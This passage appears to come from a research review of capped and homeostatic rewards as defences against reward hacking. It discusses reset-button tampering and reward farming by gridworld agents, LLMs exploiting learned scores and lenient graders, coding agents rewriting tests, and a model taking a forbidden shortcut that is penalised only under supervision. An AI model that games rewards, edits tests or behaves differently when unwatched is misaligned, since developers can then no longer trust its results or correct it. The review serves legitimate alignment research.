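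A uniformly random agent would press "done" on 14.3% of steps. When needs grew slowly, the agents pressed it on 6.1% of steps with normalisation and 9.6% without. When needs grew quickly, they pressed it on 27.0% with normalisation and 18.9% without. The 9.6% is little evidence of learned tampering, because matched agents whose button did nothing still pressed it on 8.1% of steps. In the other three settings, agents with a working reset pressed the button far more often than matched agents without one, so the reset did influence what they learned.

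Even these diffuse policies kept the needs low. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, their average drive was between 0.018 and 0.043, and they collected 93 to 96% of the possible relief. They picked up the key in 73 to 92% of training episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17%, and most episodes ran close to the time limit.

### An untested explanation

Metoyer suggests that random behaviour already kept the agent's needs too low. A random agent presses "done" about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, which should be enough to earn most of the capped reward. After that, the reward for relief can teach it little except when to press. This agent rarely reaches the goal, and advantage normalisation measures that rare success against frequent small rewards from resetting. The press rates partly fit this account because they rose well above chance early in training and then fell. But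 Metoyer did not measure a random agent or test the explanation directly.

The agents had opportunities to learn the task. According to the training logs, half the tampering runs in DoorKey had reached the goal by step 27,344, and only one of the 80 never did. Metoyer predicted that at least a fifth of the runs that reached the goal and later failed would have partly learned the task first, but only 7 of 77 had. Most agents therefore never acquired the skill, rather than giving it up in favour of tampering.

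Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, since the agents also failed without it. Another possible cause is that regular resets remove most of the reward that guides the agent through the task. Under the reward formula, picking up the key or opening the door earns about 0.25 without a reset. With slow growth and normalisation, the tampering agents reset their needs about every 16 steps. A need that starts from zero grows to only about 0.1 in that time, so relieving it earns roughly 0.01.

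This would be enough to explain the failures without normalisation, where the task reward alone produced no solved runs either. It doesn't explain KeyCorridor, where the task reward alone was enough in all 20 runs, so something about the reset must have interfered with learning from the goal. Resetting the needs automatically at random moments could separate the two effects, because it would remove the guidance without rewarding any particular action.

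### Charging for the reset

Metoyer next subtracted a cost from the reward for every press, using DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation.

| Cost per press | Solved runs out of 20 | Median share of steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

The success at a penalty of 0.1 was a surprise, because Metoyer had predicted only 3 solved runs. Agents still learned more slowly than they did without a reset action. Over all of training, they succeeded in about 60% of episodes on average, compared with 90% without the action.

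A small penalty can deter the optimal policy from tampering because the policy gains so little by it. Metoyer computed the optimal policy exactly on a smaller, simplified grid and found that the reset was worth only 0.012, since picking up the key and opening the door relieve the needs anyway. The optimal agent never presses when the penalty for pressing is above 0.0114.

The learning agents changed their behaviour between a penalty of 0.01 per press and one of 0.1, and Metoyer tested no values in between. A rough calculation is consistent with the idea that acting at random had been too rewarding at the lower penalties. At 0.1 per press, a random agent's total discounted penalty over a long episode is about 1.4, almost twice the maximum reward from relief. At 0.01 it is only about 0.14, so random behaviour still earns a fair net reward.

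This remedy has limited practical use, because a designer who can identify every act of tampering well enough to penalize it could often just block it. The harder cases are those where the agent finds a way to tamper with its reward that the designer has overlooked.

### Where the benefit came from

Without a reset, the three needs helped agents learn DoorKey. Metoyer tested whether this was because growing needs create useful urgency, by stopping the needs from growing. Agents whose needs grew by 1/160 per step first solved the task after a median of 311,832 steps, compared with 283,424 for agents whose needs never grew. The agents with growing needs were therefore slower, not faster, though the difference was not statistically significant. All four predictions about urgency failed. The help apparently came from rewarding the key and the door once each, steps that the designer already knew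 were useful.

The need to explore also did poorly on its own. Metoyer compared it with a novelty bonus of 1/√N for the Nth sight of a view within an episode, a satiating reward with no set point. The novelty bonus led to 17 solved runs out of 20, while the need to explore led to 11 when it grew by 1/640 per step and none when it grew by 1/160. On a larger grid than in training, the figures were 8, 6 and 0 in the same order, and the gap between 8 and 6 could easily be chance. These runs give no reason to prefer a homeostatic reward for exploration, though it may have other advantages.

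### Farming without a reset

Agents could also exploit their needs without tampering, by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up. Metoyer counted a run as farming if the agent averaged more than five rewarded repeats per episode and had not solved the task.

In DoorKey with normalisation, farming became more common as needs grew faster. None of 20 runs farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, 4 did at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. All nine unsolved runs at 1/40 in the results table were farming.

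Farming left these agents worse off. At a growth rate of 1/20, they kept the need to grasp low while the other two needs stayed close to their maximum. An episode that ends with two needs at 1 has a final drive of at least 2, so its undiscounted reward for relief is at most 0.75 − 2 = −1.25. Metoyer measured rewards between −1.54 and −1.27. Because needs stop growing at 1, an agent that has neglected two of them loses nothing more by continuing to neglect them, which may partly explain why farming persists.

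Turning off advantage normalisation ended the farming. Metoyer trained agents at 1/40 with the reward for relief at half, normal and double strength. With normalisation, 6, 9 and 12 of 20 runs farmed, and without it none did at any strength. Metoyer had instead predicted that a stronger reward would increase farming and that normalisation would remove this effect. A later pre-registered comparison at normal strength confirmed the difference, as 9 runs farmed with normalisation and none without it.

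However, agents with only the task reward needed normalisation to learn DoorKey at all. Turning it off doesn't always prevent farming, either. When Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed bonus for every event, with no cap, all 20 runs without normalisation farmed it, averaging about 297 pick-ups and a bonus of 77 per episode. None of the comparable agents farmed the capped reward. This difference is the best evidence in the experiment that penalising renewed need discourages farming.

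In KeyCorridor, agents tried farming and then stopped. At growth rates of 1/160, 1/40 and 1/20, median pick-ups peaked early in training at 8.0, 12.4 and 28.3 per episode but ended between 1.0 and 1.7. Every run solved the task, although Metoyer had predicted that 12 of 20 runs would farm at the fastest rate. KeyCorridor turned out to be the easier task, which might be why its agents stopped farming.

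Metoyer could not find a rule that predicts when farming takes hold. One attempt combined growth rate, discount factor and reward strength into a single measure of temptation. It predicted that at most 2 of 10 runs would farm with γ lowered to 0.95, but 7 still did, as before. Another idea was that agents get stuck farming because they start before they have found the goal. But starting them in the goal room early in training did not reduce farming, which occurred in 10 of 20 runs, compared with 9 otherwise.

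### How far the results reach

Metoyer registered 94 predictions and tests, grouped into 23 hypotheses, 9 of which failed. Two failures not yet described came from how the runs were labelled. All ten runs of a control that rewarded each event only once per episode were labelled as farming, but the agents were just prolonging their episodes. Metoyer also expected normalisation to increase repeated tampering, defined as more than five presses per episode. Every tampering run passed that threshold with or without normalisation, as even a random agent would in an episode of 600 steps.

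The main effect of the reset is too large and consistent to be plausibly due to chance. Whether it generalises is much less certain. Metoyer used one learning algorithm on two small tasks, and varied little in the algorithm apart from normalisation. PPO includes a term that encourages random behaviour, and the strength of that term could matter a great deal because the failed policies are nearly random. The software also missed door openings during the first episode in each of 16 parallel copies of the environment. This affects a small part of training, but Metoyer did not rerun the experiments with the error corrected. The paper is a single-author preprint, and no one appears to have published an independent replication.

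### Televisions, drugs and boats

Earlier experiments let agents exploit internal rewards that had no cap. Burda, Edwards and colleagues gave agents a curiosity reward for observations they predicted badly (*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, 2018). In a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 at the end, agents without curiosity never found the goal, while curious ones typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

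Random pictures on a television never become predictable, so they keep earning reward for a curious agent, and *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) notes that watching them can maximise the agent's total return. For example, if each new picture earned 0.02, an endless supply would be worth 2 at γ = 0.99, twice as much as the goal. The television is therefore a problem of incentives, unlike Metoyer's reset. The clearest case of such a problem is a demonstration in *AIXIjs* (2017), where one square of a grid lets the agent replace all its later rewards with a number around 10¹⁶.

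*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the television problem as still open and proposes rewarding agents for improving their predictions instead of for prediction errors. This reward is satiating because the agent earns less as it masters a subject. The agent earns nothing from random pictures because it never gets better at predicting them.

*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) describes experiments that added a "drug" to the game Snake. In the game, a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. In one experiment, the drug gave 1.5 times as much reward as a normal seed and made the snake grow by 4 units instead of 1. In another, it gave 6 times as much reward and made the snake grow by 8 units. Both groups of agents scored lower than agents for which the drug had no effect.

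This is weak evidence of addiction. The agents ate only slightly more drugs than seeds, and the difference was not significant. The drug also made the game harder by lengthening the snake, which could lower scores without any compulsion to eat it. A control in which the drug caused growth but gave no reward would have separated the two effects. Behzadan and colleagues also derived a condition that guarantees addictive behaviour and state that their second drug met it. But by their formula, the drug's reward would have had to be more than 55 times a seed's on their board, and they used only 6 times.

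Metoyer considers Çağatan and Zhao's *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) the closest parallel. They trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of small grid worlds. In one, a boat is supposed to complete laps of a circular track and earns reward for crossing arrows along it. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The larger models earned about 22 points this way, while their score for actual progress, which they never saw, stayed near zero. A stronger model that completed laps without this training earned 24 points and scored 48 for progress. The reward gave the trained models little reason to prefer laps, and they settled on stepping back and forth before they had ever tried a lap.

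Çağatan and Zhao tried to prevent this by rewarding more varied choices. A small bonus did not break the loop, and one ten times larger made the models' output incoherent. Metoyer's agents had the opposite problem. Their choices stayed varied throughout training, so the obvious thing to try with them would be a weaker bonus for randomness.

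## Capped and saturating rewards in language-model training

No formula can compute how good a written answer is, so developers often train a second model to score a language model's answers. The score is approximate, and a language model that optimises it for long enough starts to produce useless answers that score highly. Capping the reward can delay this considerably. A cap does not help when a grader marks a wrong answer as correct, because that answer then earns the full reward.

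### How a learned score goes wrong

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one people prefer. The reward model gives each answer a number, and training adjusts these numbers so that

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A lead of 0 points means a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so the score has no natural zero and no upper limit.

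An algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to raise this score. Most developers also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's answers become less like those it gave before this training.

A reward model scores answers most reliably when they resemble those it learned from, but even then it makes many mistakes. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reward model trained for its experiments was right on about 70% of held-out comparisons. The errors grow as the language model moves towards unusual answers, and training favours the answers that the reward model overrates most.

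The same thing can happen without any training. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model write many answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers peaked at 79.3% but fell to 71.5% with 512 answers to choose from. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

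In one training example from Fu and colleagues, a model asked to prepare slides on chip design in aerospace wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics". In another, a model asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas described the beaches at length without giving a price.

### Flattening the score

A saturating transform makes each further point of score worth less. The version that Fu and colleagues recommend, Preference As Reward (PAR), is

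reward = σ(score − reference score)

The reference score is the reward model's score for an answer from the original model. The formula can also be averaged over several such answers. Under the reward model's own formula, this reward is the predicted chance that people would prefer the new answer to the reference answer.

The table shows how much reward one more point of score adds, depending on the answer's lead over the reference. The log-sigmoid is the logarithm of σ, an earlier transform.

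| Change in lead | Raw score | Ceiling at 5 | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −5 | 1 | 1 | 0.0042 | 0.996 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.380 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.186 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| 6 to 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |

PAR caps the reward for each answer at 1. It scores each answer independently of earlier ones, so the reward for a good answer doesn't fall with repetition, as the forager's reward does.

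The cap limits how far the best possible policy can shift probability towards high-scoring answers. If the KL penalty has weight β, this policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose β = 0.1 and one answer scores 6 points above the reference while another scores the same as the reference. Using the raw score multiplies the first answer's probability relative to the second's by e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. Using the sigmoid multiplies it by about 145, and even an infinite lead could not raise this factor above about 148. The limit resembles a quantilizer's, but it describes the best possible policy, not what training will find.

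However, a sigmoid cap doesn't change which of two answers ranks higher, so using one in the experiment by Yu and colleagues would have selected the same bad answers from the 512. Yu and colleagues instead changed the ranking by lowering the scores of unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, then subtracted the network's prediction error from the score. Accuracy with 512 answers rose from 71.5% to 81.1%.

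### What the cap did in training

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. They compared PAR with the raw score and seven other methods. They used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge the trained models' answers against those of the starting model, which therefore has a win rate of 50%. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark for most of these methods. An epoch is one pass through the training prompts.

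| Method | Reward | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clip | Score kept within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Log-sigmoid | Log-sigmoid of the lead over a high reference score | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| WARM | Score from several reward models merged into one | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Minmax | Score rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
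| PAR | Sigmoid of the lead over the reference | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The last column shows that every method produced a good model at some point, and that PAR's best was no better than plain PPO's. The cap kept the model good for longer, which is useful because developers often cannot tell when quality has peaked. A developer who could stop plain PPO at the right moment would get an equally good model without the cap. In a second epoch, WARM and Minmax declined while PAR held up. Fu and colleagues still expect hacking to appear if training continues long enough.

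They also tested a hard ceiling on the reward. Lowering it reduced hacking, and so did raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1.

A reward limit has to be set at the right level and stay there. Clip's limit follows the running average, so it rises with the model's scores, which is probably why Clip did no better than plain PPO. A sigmoid of the raw score, without subtracting a reference, did much worse than PAR despite having the same maximum. If ordinary answers already score 4, such a sigmoid is nearly flat around their scores before training begins. This is the set-point problem again, but here a badly placed limit makes the model learn too little instead of pursuing one goal at the expense of others.

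Even PAR's curve flattens rather late. Fu and colleagues found that the predicted chance of being preferred matched the judge's verdicts only up to about 0.8. That corresponds to a lead of 1.39 points, where the sigmoid's slope is still 0.16, compared with 0.25 at its steepest. The model therefore still has a fair incentive to raise its score into the range where the score is unreliable.

The weaker incentive may not explain the whole benefit of a cap, which may also help by keeping the learning algorithm from breaking down. PPO has to learn a value estimate, and very large rewards make this harder. Fu and colleagues prove that bounded rewards limit how widely returns can vary, and they observed steadier value learning under PAR. When Gemma2-2B was trained with A2C, which also learns value estimates, its win rate collapsed to 0.40 without a cap but stayed near 0.74 with one. With GRPO, which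 needs no value estimates, the same model was stable with or without a cap.

The benefit of PAR also varied between models. Under PPO, Llama3.1-8B hacked the raw score and then collapsed, but it trained steadily with PAR. PAR made little difference for Qwen3-4B.

### Weights and penalties that change during training

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposed the log-sigmoid transform to concentrate training on poor answers. In the first row of the table of transforms, a small improvement to a very bad answer adds almost a full point under the log-sigmoid but almost nothing under the sigmoid.

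The paper also addresses how to combine several scores. Adding their log-sigmoids ranks answers by the product of the predicted probabilities that each answer is preferred to the reference on each criterion. Suppose one answer scores 3 points above the reference on helpfulness and 3 below it on safety, while another matches the reference on both. Their raw totals are equal, but their log-sigmoid totals are −3.10 and −1.39, so the balanced answer ranks higher, as it did with the forager's square roots.

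Moskovitz and colleagues took a different approach in 2023, which Fu and colleagues cite for the idea that hacking begins once a score passes some threshold. They gave each score a threshold and let its weight in the total reward adapt during training. A simple rule of this kind is

new weight = old weight + 0.1 × (threshold − average score), but never below 0

With a threshold of 5 and a starting weight of 1, average scores of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 give weights of 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.0. The weight acts like a drive, growing while the average score is below the threshold and shrinking once it is above. Because the weight accumulates earlier shortfalls, it is still above its starting value when the average reaches 6. This kind of lag makes an agent overshoot its set point.

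The forager's drive was part of its own state, whereas here the drive belongs to the training procedure. The language model doesn't observe the reward weights, and they no longer affect it after training, so it doesn't learn to seek less of something once it has had enough. It keeps whatever habits the changing reward produced.

Dynalize, a method from October 2026, changes the reward in a more specific way. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use one language model to look for bad habits in the answers that training is reinforcing. Every five training steps it reads 32 answers and may add one new penalty to a list. Another language model then checks every answer against the list, and

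reward = score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

When no sampled answer triggers a penalty any more, the system removes it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on counselling replies, and separately on short stories. They measured quality with external benchmarks. The scores given here are averages over the last 50 steps.

| Task and reward | Reward-model score | Benchmark at its peak | Benchmark at the end |
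|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, score only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, score only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With Dynalize, "Okay" spread in the same way until the penalties explicitly included it.

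Unlike PAR, Dynalize improved the best checkpoint as well as the last one. This is probably because penalties can move a bad answer below a good one, while a cap doesn't change the ranking of answers. The uncertainty correction by Yu and colleagues could also change the ranking in this way, and it too raised peak accuracy on GSM8K, from 79.3% to 82.6%.

Each penalty subtracts 0.5, so a habit that adds more than that to the score still increases the reward if only one penalty covers it. Baldo and colleagues used the same 0.5 for both tasks, although story scores reached about 12 and counselling scores about 1. Once a penalty has left the list, the habit can return unpenalised until the system detects it again. The method also depends on a language model detecting the habit.

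### How normalisation can undo a cap

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to each prompt and normalises their advantages within that group. This normalisation divides by the group's standard deviation, which can restore the incentive to raise the reward further after a saturating transform has removed it.

The following derivation uses two answers with leads of 6 and 7 points. The sigmoid turns these into rewards of 0.9975 and 0.9991, a difference of 0.0016. Their average is 0.9983 and their standard deviation is 0.0008, so the advantages are

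(0.9975 − 0.9983)/0.0008 ≈ −1 and (0.9991 − 0.9983)/0.0008 ≈ +1

Leads of 1 and 2 give the same advantages, and so would the raw scores. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) states the general rule that, with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. Some programs divide by one less than the group size when computing the standard deviation. This makes the advantages −0.71 and +0.71, but they still do not depend on how far apart the rewards are.

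In larger groups, the effect depends on which answers are present. Here the group also contains two weaker answers.

| Lead over the reference | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, normalised | −1.15 | −0.82 | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.7311 | 0.9975 | 0.9991 |
| Sigmoid, normalised | −1.47 | −0.36 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In this group the cap still has an effect after normalisation, because the two best answers receive almost the same advantage. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains why, though for a different nonlinear transform. Normalisation cancels any change that only shifts or stretches the rewards, but a curve also changes their relative spacing. As training succeeds, weak answers become rare and more groups contain only high scores. The curve is almost straight across a group of similar scores, so normalisation cancels most of its effect just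 when the cap is supposed to protect the model.

With a hard ceiling of 5, by contrast, leads of 6 and 7 both earn exactly 5, so the group has no spread and the answers give no signal. This protection fails if the reward also contains even a tiny penalty for length, because that penalty becomes the only difference between the answers and normalisation expands it to full size.

Fu and colleagues also tried PAR with GRPO, which provides a partial test. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw score and to about 0.62 with PAR, so the cap still helped. On Qwen3-4B, the raw score did slightly better than PAR, with final win rates of 0.84 and 0.81. These results are consistent with normalisation weakening the cap's effect without cancelling it. They don't isolate the cause, because the comparison has no runs that use the cap without the division.

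A closer test of the mechanism comes from Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, although it uses a different kind of bounded reward. Language models carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and earned 10 for success. They also earned a small reward whenever they predicted the next observation better than they had predicted the previous one, and lost it when they did worse:

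extra reward = 0.1 × (accuracy now − accuracy before)

Like a homeostatic reward, this sum telescopes. Over a whole episode it cannot exceed 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

With normalisation, the ALFWorld runs that kept this extra reward collapsed. The models' predictions became almost perfect, but their success rate fell almost to zero. When every attempt in a group fails, the small extra reward can be the main difference between attempts, and dividing by the standard deviation scales it up to full size. Making the reward ten times smaller changed nothing, because the division cancels the factor. When Wang removed only this division, the agents did about as well as those without the extra reward.

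The division also applied to the rewards of individual steps, which kept fluctuating even though their sum was limited. A homeostatic reward could fail in the same way, because its ceiling limits the total, which this kind of normalisation never uses. Metoyer's farming agents may have been a milder case. Wang's paper is a single-author preprint, and its prediction reward is not a capped quality score, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the danger to methods like PAR.

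*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) found a similar problem when training models to recommend items. The reward for an answer was the share of people who had named the items on its list. If one answer in a group matched a single person out of 40 and the rest matched nobody, normalisation gave that match as much weight as agreement among all 40. One training run diverged. Another model, trained with a control on answer length, did well under the same reward, so the paper treats this amplification as a worst case.

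Developers can leave out the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, only subtracts the average. Dynalize does the same. But the division also lets a model learn from small rewards that matter. *GDPO* (2026) reports that in a test on tool use, removing the division reduced the share of correctly formatted answers from 76% to zero, because the model never learned from the format part of the reward.

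### Graders that accept wrong answers

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the learned score with a checker that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This reward is already capped, so no answer can earn more by being more extreme, but models still hack it.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studied a checker that accepted some wrong answers. Before training, the model already gave more wrong answers that passed the checker than correct answers. After GRPO training on only 320 sampled responses, the share of answers that passed rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern.

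Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, added a loophole to the prompts of mathematics problems that let a model pass without solving them. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters reached a pass rate near 0.9 within about 50 training steps. On problems without the loophole, its accuracy peaked at about 0.51, then fell to 0.19 after one epoch and to zero after two. Deng and colleagues propose restricting how training can change the model, while keeping the same reward. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples, then let reinforcement learning change it only along the main directions in which this training had changed it. With this method, accuracy stayed above 0.5 after two epochs. The study is preliminary, and the method requires clean examples.

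In programming, the checker is usually a set of tests, which an agent may be able to edit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists rewriting tests among the ways coding agents get around the task. Suppose an agent can solve a problem honestly 30% of the time, but can make the tests pass 99% of the time by changing them. If a pass earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is 0.30 for honest work and 0.99 for tampering. Reducing the reward for a pass to 0.5 halves both, so tampering still has the higher expected reward. A sigmoid also can't separate real passes from false ones, because it gives every pass one value and every fail another.

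The gridworld study by Çağatan and Zhao includes a task with a similar flaw. An agent earns most of its reward once, for reaching a goal, and loses reward for taking a forbidden shortcut only if a supervisor is present. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward but 13.4 on a hidden score that always penalises the shortcut. This is weaker evidence of deliberate exploitation than it may appear, because the prompts did not explain the rules and the models took the shortcut even when the supervisor was present. The result still shows that a limited reward can be high for behaviour the designer wanted to prevent.

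A cap counters over-optimisation because the harm comes from pursuing ever higher values of an imperfect score, and the cap removes most of the reward for doing so. It does not help when a grader accepts a wrong answer, because that answer already earns the maximum reward, as an honest solution would. Preventing this requires a better grader or a way to stop the model from reaching answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

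Even so, the cap limits how much a hack can gain, as it did when the forager could take over the forest. A model that solves 95% of problems honestly can add at most 0.05 to its average reward by cheating, while one that solves only 10% can add up to 0.9. Training also reinforces cheating more on hard problems. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard problem, and seven fail honestly while one passes by cheating. GRPO gives the cheating answer an advantage of 2.65. On an easy problem where seven of the eight answers pass, one of them by cheating, the cheating answer gets only 0.38. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0.875 and 0.125, so the ratio is seven to one either way.

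## Language models asked to keep quantities in balance

Developers can also describe a bounded goal in text to an already trained language model, report the rewards after every action, and check whether the model stops when it has enough. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, this way. Both mostly kept a single quantity near its target, but with two quantities they often drove one far past its target. The models' weights never changed, so the experiment shows whether a model follows a bounded goal in its instructions, but not what training on such a goal would produce.

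### Four tasks in text

Each model ran 10 trials of 100 steps on each task. At every step, the model received the current figures and its latest rewards, one for each goal, and replied with one or two whole numbers. All its earlier replies remained in its context.

In the sustainability task, the model harvests potatoes, which regrow faster when more of them remain. In the single-quantity homeostasis task, it eats potatoes to keep an internal level near a target while the level also rises and falls at random. The third task has two such levels, each with a target of 100 and its own food supply. In the fourth, the model divides up to 10 units per step between two goals that have diminishing returns and no upper target.

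The homeostasis tasks are easy to play well. If a level is too low, the model should eat about as much as is missing. If it is too high, the model should eat nothing and wait, because it can't lower the level itself. Small deviations aren't penalized. The model does get a positive reward for eating, which gives it some incentive to eat, but Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, reports that in runs that went far past the target, the rewards turned negative and the models kept eating anyway.

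### Where the models failed

Neither model found a steady harvest in the sustainability task. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and slowed the regrowth. GPT-4o mini let the potatoes reach their maximum of 20 and then took too few. In one trial it repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4, although the stock returned to 20 after each one.

The most extreme failure came from GPT-4o mini in the task with two levels, A and B. The table shows some of its steps.

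| Step | Units eaten for A | Units eaten for B | A relative to target | B relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0 | +4 | −3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −2 | +24 |
| 31 | 0 | 15 | +6 | +309 |
| 35 | 0 | 35 | +6 | +418 |
| 45 | 0 | 80 | −2 | +955 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | +10,984 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | +3 | +10,978 |

The model did well for the first few steps. It then began to eat for B when B was already high, and by step 30 the excess was 301 units. The random changes in the published logs never lower a level by more than 7 units per step, so B would have needed at least 43 steps without eating to return to 100. Instead, the model ate 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount by 5 each time.

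This count explains almost the whole result. Pihlakas and Kuriakose print only some of the steps, but if the model followed the same pattern in the rest, it ate for B 63 times between steps 31 and 99, a total of 10,710 units. Adding the earlier excess of 301 gives 11,011, which is 33 more than the recorded figure, and the random changes can easily account for the difference. In the printed steps, A was never more than 10 units from its target.

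Claude 3.5 Haiku failed most clearly in the task with diminishing returns. It had 10 units to divide at each step, and from step 3 to step 11 it gave the first goal 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10, and the second goal the rest. Increasing the first goal's share was sensible at first, because the second goal was ahead. By step 7 the totals were 149 and 151, and the model should have gone back to an even split, but it kept shifting units to the first goal. It gave that goal all 10 units from step 11 to the end, and finished with 1,076 for the first goal and 154 for the second.

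Neglecting one goal can reduce the reward by less than one might expect from the totals. If the reward for each goal were the square root of its total (an illustration, not the formula in the experiment), the final totals would give a combined reward of 45.2, compared with 49.6 for an even split. But the next unit would have earned about 2.6 times as much in the neglected goal, so the feedback favoured going back to it.

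Pihlakas and Kuriakose also tried stating in the prompt that balancing the totals was beneficial. This helped, but didn't prevent every failure. In one trial with the hint, GPT-4o mini started with an even split and moved one unit per step to the second goal, which was already ahead. It reached a split of 0 and 10 at step 6 and stayed there, ending with totals of 125 and 1,105.

### Runaway optimisation or self-imitation

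Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimisers, agents that pursue one quantity without limit. They suggest that the models may default to maximising when they are uncertain. Their alternative explanation is self-imitation, in which a model increasingly continues the pattern of its own recent replies and is influenced less by its instructions and the current figures. For example, 35 is the obvious continuation of "15, 20, 25, 30" for a language model, which produces text by predicting what comes next.

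The printed logs fit self-imitation better. Food was unlimited in the homeostasis tasks, so an agent maximizing B could have eaten a million units on the first step. It would also have had no reason to stop eating for B on the steps when it ate for A, since the two supplies were independent. GPT-4o mini did stop on those steps, then continued the earlier sequence of amounts. It ate 80 units for B at step 45, none at step 46 while it ate for A, and 85 at step 47.

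In another trial, when B was more than 200 units above its target, GPT-4o mini counted down, eating 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and then 3 units for B. A maximiser would not have reduced the amount, and a model following the instructions would have eaten nothing.

But self-imitation does not explain why the model could keep regulating A correctly for 100 steps while ignoring the same kind of information about B. It also does not obviously explain why both models coped with a single level, where they too had their own replies to copy. A later revision of *BioBlue* gives self-imitation more prominence and proposes that repeated patterns in the text make the model more likely to continue them, but it leaves open why the results differ between one goal and several.

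One possible reason is that waiting is less often the right reply when there are two levels. Suppose each level is at or above its target half the time, independently of the other. Eating nothing is then correct on half the steps with one level but only a quarter with two, so the model has fewer examples of waiting to copy. This would fit Pihlakas and Kuriakose's observation that the models could wait in the single-level task but had trouble waiting with two levels. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

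Pihlakas and Kuriakose have two further hypotheses. One is that long repetitive tasks gradually shift a model's internal activity towards more erratic behaviour. The other is that developers may have trained the models on a plain sum of rewards for several goals. Such a sum often gives a model no reason to balance the goals, and the models may have continued this unbalanced behaviour in new tasks. They expect that training on concave rewards would encourage balance. Their experiment can't support or refute this, because they did no training and don't know exactly how OpenAI and Anthropic trained these models.

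A fairly easy experiment could distinguish self-imitation from other explanations for the failures. In the homeostasis and balancing tasks, the current figures are enough to choose the right action, so a researcher could delete the model's earlier replies and see whether the failures disappear. Pihlakas proposed this in June 2025, along with the reverse test of inserting runaway replies into the history of a model that is doing well. He noted that a model without its history might still infer from an extreme level that it was supposed to keep going, and he would regard that as an important result in itself. No results from either test appear to have been published.

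### How common the failures are

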